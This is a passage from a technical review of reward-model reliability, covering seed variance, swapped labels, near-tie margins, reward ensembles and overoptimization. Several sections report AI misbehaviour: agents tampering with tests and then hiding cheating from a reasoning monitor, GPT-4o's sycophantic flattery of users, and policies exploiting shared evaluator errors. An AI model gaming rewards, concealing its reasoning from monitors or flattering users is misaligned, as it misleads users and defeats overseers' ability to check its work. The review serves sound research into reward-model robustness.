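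Each reward model's picks scored lower under the other reward models than under the model itself, which suggests that their disagreements were not just harmless choices among equally good responses. With 16 summaries to choose from at the largest size, the chosen summary scored 1.78 points higher than a single random summary under the reward model that chose it. The gain was 1.58 points under reward models from the same pretrained model and 1.35 under those from different pretrained models. About 11% of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the single reward model, and another 13% to its pretraining seed.

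As policy training went on, different reward models' rankings of the policy's new summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining seeds.

The seed also affected how often policies used lists. In the assistant data, about 8% of the preferred responses and about 8% of the rejected ones contained lists, so the comparisons gave little reason to favor lists overall. Yet when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, the policies trained against three of the five used lists in roughly half of their responses.

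### Why pretraining can matter so much

The pretraining seed in this experiment determined both a model's initial weights and which text it read, because no model completed even one pass through its dataset. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) partly separates these two effects. It trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy on several benchmarks. Substantial differences remained when it fixed the data order and varied only the initial weights.

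Yang and Park suggest how such differences survive later training. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. But after the models were fine-tuned on a new task about angles, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

The cause seems to be the internal map each model had formed of the cities. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal representation of a good one, the poor models' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left their accuracy near 7%. A similar transfer worked in two ordinary language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

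None of these models produced rewards, so the link to reward models is an inference, but it would fit the disk-cleaning problem. If one pretrained model represents "asks first" and "is polite" as nearly the same thing and another represents them as distinct, training both on the same comparisons could lead to different margins for a curt response that asks first.

### Score variance and margin variance

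Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. They then used the models to score the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for one response ranged from 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7 points.

Such figures sound alarming beside a margin of 0.02, but they may come largely from additive constants, which cancel in a margin. Suppose three reward models score the disk request like this:

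| | Asking | Deleting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Model 2 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 0.02 |
| Model 3 | −1.98 | −2.00 | 0.02 |

The score for asking has a variance of 9, while the margin has a variance of zero. In general,

Var(r_ask − r_delete) = Var(r_ask) + Var(r_delete) − 2 Cov(r_ask, r_delete)

where the covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together from one reward model to the next. If each score has a variance of 4 and the two have a correlation of 0.99, the margin's variance is only 0.08. If the correlation is 0.5, it is 4.

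Banerjee and colleagues plotted the variance of the margin across the ten models for each pair and call it "substantial", which shows that the models differ by more than additive constants. But they don't state how large the variance is, so a developer can't infer much from the range of 3 to 14 about how often a choice would flip.

Even the variance of the margin can mislead, because reward models may differ in scale. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme example from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and computes margins from the policy's own probabilities. After 1,000 steps, four seeds had margins of 785, 2,219, 152 and 348. All four were positive, but the largest was almost fifteen times the smallest.

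A developer needs to know the margin's spread relative to its average, or the share of reward models that reverse the order. If the margin follows a bell curve with a variance of 4, it has the wrong sign in 2.3% of models when its average is 4 and in 49.6% when its average is 0.02.

The ten models in this experiment were also not fully independent. Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete reward model from Gemma-2B, froze everything except its scoring layer, and trained ten scoring layers in parallel. All ten used the same 2,048 internal features, so the experiment couldn't measure differences that come from pretraining.

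This setup could also have inflated the variance of the scores. A layer's random initial weights can add the same amount to every response's score, and that amount can remain after training because comparisons depend only on the differences between scores.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found a similar contrast in a reward model for images that adds random noise to its input before scoring it. At high noise levels the scores varied much more, but the model still usually gave the same image in a pair the higher score. The randomness came from the noise and not from training, so the result supports the distinction between scores and choices but doesn't measure the effect of a seed.

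### Seeds of the trained policy

Policies trained with the same reward model can still differ a good deal. Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 eighty times with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the average of the ten scores as the reward. In 29% of the runs, a larger reward model rated the trained policy below the original GPT-2. Some of the variation between runs may come from which responses were sampled for the test.

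In other experiments, the seed changes the size of an effect but not its direction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three language models on answers to survey questions. A chosen share of the answers matched the majority view of Democrats, and the rest matched that of Republicans. When the mix was uneven, the models favored the more common side more strongly than the data did.

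This pattern appeared with all three seeds that Liu and colleagues tried. The seeds changed the order of the data, the initial LoRA weights and the answers sampled during GRPO. The measure of political lean runs from 0 to 1, and its typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method.

On two of the three models, results varied more between seeds after supervised training followed by GRPO than after supervised training alone, with standard deviations of 0.064 against 0.033 and 0.023. Liu and colleagues suggest that different seeds lead a model to sample different answers and so receive different rewards. That is plausible, but they didn't track individual answers or rewards to check it.

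Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two language models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. To measure safety, they then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply with more of these requests in every case. In the most extreme case, a model with one billion parameters complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

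The seed may not account for all of that gap. The range seems to come from tests in which the models sampled their responses at random. With 440 requests, such sampling could produce a typical range of up to about five points among five identical models, and Fraser and colleagues picked out the widest range they saw. They also used no reward model, so the result shows how much a safety score can move between runs but does not measure margins.

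Sometimes changing the seed reverses the sign of a result. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on faithful reasoning, trained policies with two reward objectives and three seeds each. Under the objective that rewarded accuracy, its measure of behavioral dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the three seeds, so a developer who ran only the second would have reported the opposite effect. The spread between runs was also larger than the difference between the two objectives.

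The error bars on a benchmark score usually leave out the variation between training runs, because they reflect only the sampling variance from the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model repeatedly with the same recipe and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance.

### Stable averages and unstable choices

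Average results often hold up across random seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared two methods of preference training on a seven-billion-parameter model, and its own method won by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points with three seeds. But the three models may still have done well on different prompts.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They measured how much the overall score varied and how often each pair of models gave different answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points, but two models gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions.

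When two models answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is right. If each is right on about half of the disputed questions, they have about the same accuracy. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, two models disagreed on 21% of the questions, while the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.83 points.

Near-ties produce the same pattern in a reward model. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and reward models that differ only in their seed all rank the same 850 correctly and the same 50 incorrectly. The other 100 are near-ties, which each model ranks as if by coin toss. Accuracy will average 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, about as small as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Two of these models will still disagree on about 50 of the near-ties.

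Average margins are stable for the same reason. If the seed shifts each of 1,000 margins independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average margin has a standard deviation of 0.2/√1000, or about 0.006. In practice, a seed probably shifts the margins of similar prompts together, which would make the average less stable. A whole group of requests, such as those about deleting files, could then flip at once while the benchmark average barely moved.

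All this suggests that disagreement between seeds should concentrate on near-ties, but none of these studies sorts its disagreements by each pair's margin, and we know of no other that does. In the closest result, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with fourteen seeds each and found that only models near the boundary between failing and succeeding at the new task were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. However, they compared whole models, not prompts.

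The agreement rates for two responses allow a rough prediction of how often a second reward model will reverse the first one's ranking. If the score differences, or margins, follow a bell curve, agreement of 78% implies a correlation of about 0.77 between the two models' margins, and agreement of 86% implies about 0.90. If errors are also equally large on every pair, the chance of a reversal depends on the first model's margin, measured here in standard deviations of the score differences between random responses.

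| Margin in one reward model | Reversed by a model with a different pretraining seed | Reversed by a model with the same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 15% |
| 1 | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

For the smallest margins, the choice is close to a coin toss whichever seed changes. Sharing a pretrained model matters most at moderate margins, where repeating only the reward-model training would make an order look much more stable than it is. At wide margins, actual reversal rates could be higher than predicted, since errors are probably larger on some pairs than on others. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, so other researchers could check these predictions by training reward models from them.

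## Small changes to the preference data or the mix of rewards

When developers retrain a reward model, they often change more than the seed. They may correct some labels, drop some prompts or add another reward. Unlike a new seed, a change like this can shift a whole group of margins in the same direction.

### Swapped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. One model was DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters and five seeds. The other was Gemma-2-2B, with two billion parameters and three seeds. The first model's results on unchanged test pairs were:

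| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Preferences that differ from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy stayed above 61% until more than 30% of the labels were wrong, but the margins shrank much sooner. Wu fitted a curve to the average margins and estimated that DeBERTa's margins halve when 16.3% of labels are wrong and Gemma's when 32.6% are wrong.

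Random errors in preference labels can shrink the reward margin between two responses without changing which one scores higher. If a share p of judges prefers response A and a share s of the labels is swapped at random, the share of labels favoring A becomes (1 − s)p + s(1 − p). Suppose 88% of judges prefer A, which gives a margin of about 2. Swapping 10% of the labels lowers the margin to about 1.4, and swapping 30% lowers it to about 0.6. A stays ahead until s reaches 50%, so a test that counts correct orderings barely detects the change. The effect on the policy is much larger. At β = 1, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, while a margin of 0.6 multiplies them by less than 2.

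For a small margin, the formula reduces to multiplying the margin by 1 − 2s. Swapping 30% of the labels shrinks a margin of 0.02 to 0.008, and a developer then needs about six times as many labels to be equally sure of its sign. The formula also implies that swapping a quarter of the labels should at least halve any margin. Gemma's margins shrank less than that, perhaps because the size of a network's scores also depends on how long it trains, or because the fitted curve is imprecise.

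At 10% corruption, 11% of preferences changed but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. It's unclear how many of these reversals came from the swapped labels, because Wu doesn't report how often two clean models with different seeds disagree. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reward models that shared a pretrained model disagreed on 14% of pairs of summaries even without corruption.

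Wu also swapped labels selectively, by margin. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins reversed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the 30% with the highest margins reversed only 23%. If this holds generally, it is a problem for near-ties, because judges are most likely to err on close calls, where wrong labels reverse more preferences.

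The result is surprising, though, because swapping the labels should change little where judges split almost evenly, since 51% becomes 49%. Wu explains it by saying that close pairs contribute most to what the reward model learns. But the loss produces an even larger update for a pair whose label contradicts the model's ordering, as the swapped label of a clear pair usually does. Wu doesn't specify how the margins used to sort the pairs were measured, and we'd want to know that before relying on the finding.

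As the labels became less informative, DeBERTa relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With half swapped, the comparisons contained no information about quality, yet the rank correlation with length was 0.39. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it could still favor longer responses even though the scores were close together.

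To test the effect on selection, Wu drew 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each corrupted model pick the best. A clean reward model then scored the picks. They beat a random response by 0.335 points when the training labels were clean and by about zero when half were swapped. Every corrupted model's own scores still rose as it chose from more responses, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

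Large labeling errors occur. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Asking annotators to review their choices may not catch such errors. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked why. They didn't object in 91% of 200 such trials. The review page showed only one response, so people might catch more swaps if they could see both.

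### Which wrong labels can be found

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that swapped labels are hardest to identify near a tie. Suppose a pair has one label, which is equally likely to be faithful or swapped. Even someone who knows the true margin will guess wrong about which it is with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + e^|margin|)

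A faithful label favors the worse response 12% of the time when the reward margin is 2 and 49.5% of the time when it is 0.02. At the smaller margin, a faithful label favors the better response 50.5% of the time and a swapped label favors it 49.5% of the time, so we learn almost nothing from seeing the label.

Most datasets contain fewer errors than that. If 10% of labels are swapped, a label that contradicts a margin of 5 has a 94% chance of being one of them. The chance falls to 45% for a margin of 2 and to 10.2% for a margin of 0.02, barely above the 10% base rate.

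Luo and colleagues also show that, with one label per pair, finding every swapped label requires every margin to exceed roughly the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, this threshold is about 12, which corresponds to 99.999% agreement among judges. If a fixed share of pairs has margins below some limit, the chance of finding every error approaches zero as the dataset grows.

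More labels for the same pair can help if its first label was swapped and the new ones are faithful. But for a margin of 0.02, determining which response labelers prefer more often, with a 5% chance of error, would take about 27,000 labels.

Luo and colleagues propose a training method that adjusts the weight of each preference label. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. Every label starts with a weight of 1, and the method lowers that weight if the policy being trained contradicts the label strongly enough. A label with a weight of 0.5 has no effect, and the method treats a label with a weight of 0 as reversed.

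The win rate of a language model fine-tuned with the method didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It was also higher than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The method may therefore do more than undo the artificial flips. It might also reduce the influence of errors already in the original data.

The method is designed to leave labels unchanged when the policy only mildly disagrees with them, so it does little to repair near-ties. It could also make some errors worse. Luo and colleagues' proof that it finds the right preferences assumes that the first round of training already moves the policy in the correct direction. Suppose most judges prefer deleting the family's photographs because they overlooked the missing backup. Labels from the few who noticed it will contradict the trained policy, and the method may discount or reverse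 those correct labels.

### How strong preferences make other predictions fragile

Changing a few labels on one pair can also alter the prediction for an unlabeled pair. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that this effect can be large when judges nearly all agree.

Suppose A is asking before deleting a folder, B is wiping the whole disk, and C is deleting the folder without asking. Judges have compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The Bradley–Terry model fills the gap by adding score differences:

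r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C)

If A (asking) beats B with probability 0.99, A's reward is higher than B's by log(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. If B beats C (deleting) with probability 0.01, B's reward is about 4.6 lower than C's. These differences cancel, so the model predicts a tie between asking and deleting. If the first probability rises to 0.999, the difference between A and B grows to 6.9. A now leads C by 2.3, and the model predicts that judges will prefer asking 91% of the time.

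With 1,000 comparisons of A and B, very few labels separate these cases:

| Judges who chose wiping the disk over asking | Probability that A beats B | Margin of asking over deleting | Predicted preference for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | −0.70 | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.70 | 67% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 2.31 | 91% |

The few judges who chose wiping the disk may have clicked the wrong button. Correcting nine of those clicks would turn a predicted tie between asking and deleting into a strong preference for asking, even though none of the nine judges compared those two options.

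The same nine labels matter much less when judges are divided. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 30% of the time, the model again predicts a tie. Moving nine labels raises A's win rate over B to 70.9%, but raises the prediction for asking to only 51.1%. The same 0.9-point change has a much larger effect when it goes from 99% to 99.9%, because it cuts the rate of exceptions from 1% to 0.1%, and Bradley–Terry scores depend on the ratio of choices to exceptions.

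Xu and Kankanhalli measure sensitivity as the change in one predicted probability per unit of change in another. Sensitivity is about 25 at the tie in the example. They prove that it has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty, and that the same holds for any model that turns score differences into probabilities along a smooth, symmetric S-shaped curve. They also note that training randomness or different settings, not only a changed label, could cause the initial deviation.

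When a model predicts a third preference from two strong ones, the prediction is fragile only if the two pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel, which leaves a near-tie. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.99, the model predicts that A beats C about 99.99% of the time. Raising either probability to 0.999 hardly changes that prediction.

The proof concerns the scoring rule, and Xu and Kankanhalli's example assumes that nobody compared A with C. A neural reward model may not reach the extreme scores that the labels imply, and it also learns from similar pairs. Still, the example suggests that a developer who wants to know whether judges prefer asking to deleting should compare the two directly, rather than compare each with something everyone rejects. The estimated margin between asking and deleting has a standard error of about 0.45 with 1,000 labels on each of the two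 indirect pairs, but about 0.06 with 1,000 direct comparisons.

### The two experiments in *The Policy Cliff*

Xingcheng Xu, who used theorems to explain how a tiny change in reward can switch the best action, also looked for this effect in a large model. Xu took a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles text and images, and trained it on three kinds of prompts (safety, human values and general requests), with a separate reward model for each kind.

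In the first comparison, Xu trained two models on the same prompts in the same proportions, with the same reward models for human values and general requests, but made a "slight modification" to the safety reward model for the second run. The two models performed differently on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks that were unlike the training data. Xu calls the shifts "significant and widespread" but shows the scores only in a chart, without stating the size of the changes.

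For the second comparison, Xu kept the original reward models and removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This also led to what Xu describes as a large difference in performance.

Xu considers the first comparison strong evidence that a small change in reward can shift the final policy. The training settings make that plausible. Xu scored eight responses per prompt and, as in GRPO, normalized the rewards within each group, which magnifies small differences. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001.

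But Xu doesn't quantify the modification to the safety reward model. A seemingly slight change to the model's training data or settings could reverse many wide margins, and a large change in behavior would then be unsurprising. Scoring the same responses with both versions would show how many margins changed sign and how wide those margins were.

Seed noise is the main alternative explanation. Xu reports no repeated runs with new seeds, so the differences could include ordinary variation between runs. If a benchmark score had a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, two runs with identical rewards and data would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time. Fraser and colleagues found a 9-point gap between seeds on a safety test, although for a much smaller model and a different kind of training.

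Xu's results with a second training framework weigh against this explanation, because both frameworks gave comparable training curves and final performance. If the final results were highly sensitive to chance, they would probably have differed more. However, Xu doesn't specify which runs this covers or how close the results were. Five runs with each safety reward model would be a better test. With the same 3-point standard deviation, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.9 points.

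Removing 200 prompts may also be a bigger change than it sounds. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a training method that includes ambiguous prompts to reduce refusals while maintaining safety. Such prompts help teach a model when to refuse, so removing them could change when it refuses even if no rewards were nearly tied. This comparison also doesn't directly test Xu's theorems, because the rewards for the remaining prompts didn't change.

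In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, dropping one dataset from a training mixture, or changing the proportions, greatly changed what the trained model could do. Xu calls this only suggestive evidence because nobody knows how much the change in data altered the overall reward.

A follow-up to the OpenAI experiment in which models learned to tamper with their tests is a clearer example of a broken tie. In the original experiment, an agent that tampered earned the same reward whether or not its written reasoning revealed the tampering. The follow-up penalized the agent whenever a monitor detected cheating in that reasoning. According to Xu, the agent then solved more tasks honestly, but when it did cheat, the monitor almost never caught it.

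The penalty broke the tie between open and concealed cheating in favor of concealment. Xu sees this as an example of an abrupt shift in policy but acknowledges that the size of the penalty is unknown. The experiment therefore can't show that a small penalty would have been enough.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

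OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when tested on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

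An invented example shows how several changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 0.25 under the original mix of rewards, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.10. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.05, the ideal policy responds as follows:

| Changes included | Margin for the candid answer | Share of candid answers |
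|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 99% |
| Any one | 0.15 | 95% |
| Any two | 0.05 | 73% |
| All three | −0.05 | 27% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see candor fall by only four percentage points. The loss from the third change is much larger because the first two have already brought the answers close to a tie.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and its tests didn't reveal the problem before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

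The episode supports the idea that one reward can limit a behavior that another encourages, and that changing their balance can make that behavior more common. It doesn't establish that candid and flattering answers had nearly equal rewards. OpenAI gives no reward weights or margins, and the new reward based on user ratings may have changed the mix enough to favor flattery by a wide margin on many prompts. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. Some of the sycophancy may not have come from rewards, since OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made it worse.

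To find out whether near-ties were involved, OpenAI could score matched pairs of candid and flattering answers under the old and new mixes. Old margins that were small compared with their error would support the near-tie explanation. If the old margins were wide and the new rewards reversed them, the change in the rewards was large. Three changes give only eight combinations to score, and scoring them doesn't require training a new policy for each.

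## Using several reward models to find near-ties

A developer can train several reward models and compare their margins to find out how much a margin depends on the training run. Researchers call the set of models an ensemble and each model a member.

Each reward model in the ensemble scores both behaviors, and the developer computes and normalizes each model's margin, as in the audit of a single reward model. The developer then summarizes the choice with the mean margin, the spread of the margins, and the share of models that score each behavior higher.

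### Four patterns of margins

Suppose five members score asking and deleting without asking for four different folders. All the margins are invented and already on a common scale.

| Folder | Margins for asking | Mean | Standard deviation | Members that favor asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photographs | 2.1, 1.9, 2.3, 2.0, 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 5 of 5 |
| Image previews | 0.05, −0.02, 0.03, 0, −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 of 5 |
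| Old project files | 1.5, −1.2, 0.9, −1.1, 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 3 of 5 |
| Tax records | −1.8, −2.1, −1.9, −2.2, −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.16 | 0 of 5 |

For the photographs, the members clearly prefer asking, and another training run is very unlikely to reverse the order.

The image previews are an agreed tie. The signs are mixed, but every member puts the two behaviors within 0.05 of each other.

The members disagree about the project files. Their mean margin of 0.1 slightly favors asking, but every member's own margin is further from zero. At β = 1, an agent that starts from an even split would ask 82% of the time if the developer had trained only the first member, and 23% of the time with only the second. The mean margins for the previews and the project files are both close to zero, so a developer needs the spread to tell whether the members agree on a near-tie or disagree about which option is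 better.

All five members agree about the tax records, and they are wrong. The folder holds the only copy, but the judges who labeled similar comparisons assumed that an accountant had another copy. The margins are as large and consistent as those for the photographs, so the table doesn't show that anything is wrong with this case.

Counting signs is useful because it measures disagreement about the choice itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) similarly found that disagreement about the most likely answer was a more useful guide than a broad measure of spread when choosing which examples to label for a classifier. But with only five members, unanimity can occur by chance. If each member's preference is effectively a coin toss, all five agree one time in 16, so about 62 of 1,000 such pairs would look unanimous. Ten members would all agree one time in 512.

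*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, uses a different test. It draws an interval around each response's average score, with a width that depends on how much the members' scores vary, and calls a prediction unconfident if the two intervals overlap. This test can flag a pair even when the members agree on which response is better and by how much, because their scores for each response can still differ widely. Centering each member's scores around zero reduces the problem, though *RewardUQ* notes that developers often overlook this step. Comparing margins makes centering unnecessary.

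### Errors that members share

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error like the one about the tax records. The same five margins could occur if deleting is better by about 2 and the members are right, or if asking is better by 2 and every member is off by about 4.

To see what disagreement measures, split each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent and there are J members, then

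- variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance / J
- expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

The shared variance does not appear in the second formula. For an ensemble of five reward models whose shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and whose own errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected disagreement is 0.032 and the variance of the average error is about 1.01. If we swap the two standard deviations, the expected disagreement is 25 times as large, at 0.8, but the ensemble is more accurate because the variance of its average error falls to 0.24.

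Correlated errors also limit what extra members can add. If any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then J members reduce the variance of the average error only as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. In an audit of real reward models and AI judges, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is rough because the audit measured errors against another learned model. That model's own mistakes make the panel look more correlated than it is, while any mistakes it shares with the panel stay hidden.

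A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the ensemble, and another AI judge may be a poor source of it. The same work compared two outside judges from different model families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges had a slight tendency to rank responses in opposite orders. For the tax records, the best evidence comes from checking directly whether another copy exists.

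Reward models from different pretraining runs disagree more than those that share one, as the experiments on seeds showed, so using them together can reveal errors that come from a single pretrained model. If they all learn from the same comparisons, though, they will still share errors caused by what the judges overlooked. Exposing those errors takes labels from people who had different information.

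### Combining the scores for training

For training, a developer usually has to turn the members' scores into one reward. Three rules are common:

- the mean of the members' scores
- the minimum, which uses the most pessimistic member for each response
- the mean minus a penalty for spread, such as λ times the variance

The minimum and the spread penalty are conservative rules because they lower the reward of responses on which members disagree, but they don't determine which of two disputed behaviors is better. In the project files example, suppose every member's scores are centered, so that a member with a margin of 1.5 scores asking at 0.75 and deleting at −0.75. Suppose the agent can also show the user how much space each folder takes, and every member scores this option at 0.

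| Rule | Ask | Delete without asking | Show folder sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Minimum | −0.60 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |

The variance penalty lowers the scores for asking and deleting equally, so asking still leads deleting by 0.10. The mean ranks asking first, but both conservative rules rank the third, undisputed option first. They would give the agent a reason to avoid the dispute, as long as its samples include a response that the members agree on.

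The minimum can also come from a different member for each response. Here, the second member gives the lowest score for asking, and the first gives the lowest score for deleting. No member has the resulting margin of 0.15, which hides their disagreement as much as the mean does. A developer who wants to find near-ties should save each member's margin before combining the scores.

### What ensembles do for overoptimization

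Most studies of reward-model ensembles measure overoptimization, in which harder training keeps raising the learned reward while real quality falls. They don't try to detect near-ties. Averaging the members' rewards cancels some errors, so an ensemble can reduce overoptimization without identifying any pair on which its members disagree. Even an ensemble that flags every such pair can fail to prevent overoptimization, because the policy may exploit an error that all members share.

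Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported an early and strongly positive result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with seven billion parameters to label the comparisons, and they treated its scores as the true quality. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The models in each ensemble differed only in their seeds.

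With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the true score of the selected responses by up to about 30% over the average single member. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the improvement reached about 75%. With these labels, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum score or a variance penalty did not.

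In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

The design leaves out systematic errors, such as those of real judges who all err in the same direction because they overlook a missing backup. The design treats the large reward model's judgments as correct, so that model's own errors can't count as mistakes, and the only wrong labels are random flips.

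Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a more mixed conclusion. They tested best-of-N sampling on summaries with their largest reward models, using a still larger reward model to compare each selected summary with one from the unoptimized policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models that shared a pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

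They then looked for bad habits that survived the averaging:

- The policy trained against the ensemble overused lists, as those trained against three of its five members did.
- When the reward was for summary quality, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. The longest passage copied from the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, policies trained against every member wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them.

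Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but are overconfident far from their training data. Optimization can push a policy out there, where all the ensemble's members make the same mistake. A near-tie between two familiar kinds of response lies close to the boundary, so we would expect disagreement among the members to be most informative in that case. None of these experiments tested that directly.

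Later work found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve math problems using the combined judgments of several AI evaluators. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, but after long training it kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

The choice of rule may matter less than the early results implied. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Using the mean led to a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, while using the minimum or the spread penalty led to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using all five judges improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test had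 little power to separate the rules.

Another approach, from Banerjee and colleagues, multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its score across the reward models, so the policy moves less toward responses whose scores are uncertain. This cut the share of GPT-2 runs that ended up worse than the original model from 29% to 5%, with about the same average quality. The share also fell in all six tests with two larger models, though in one only from 48% to 41%.

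Part of this gain may come from a stronger overall penalty. In Banerjee and colleagues' objectives, ordinary training has a penalty weight of 1, while the members' score variances on benchmark responses were well above 1. The method also uses the variance of each score rather than the variance of the margin, so it restrains the policy even where the members' scores differ only by a constant.

When the reward models agree, the method makes the policy respond more strongly to small margins. If two behaviors' scores have the same variance, the method in effect sets β equal to that variance. Starting from an even split, a margin of 0.02 in favor of asking would make the agent ask 50.1% of the time when the variance is 4, but 88% of the time when it is 0.01. This stronger response is appropriate if the small advantage is real, but if the models share a slight bias toward a stock phrase, it makes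 the policy use that phrase more often.

### Cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble costs several times as much as one reward model, so developers often approximate it.

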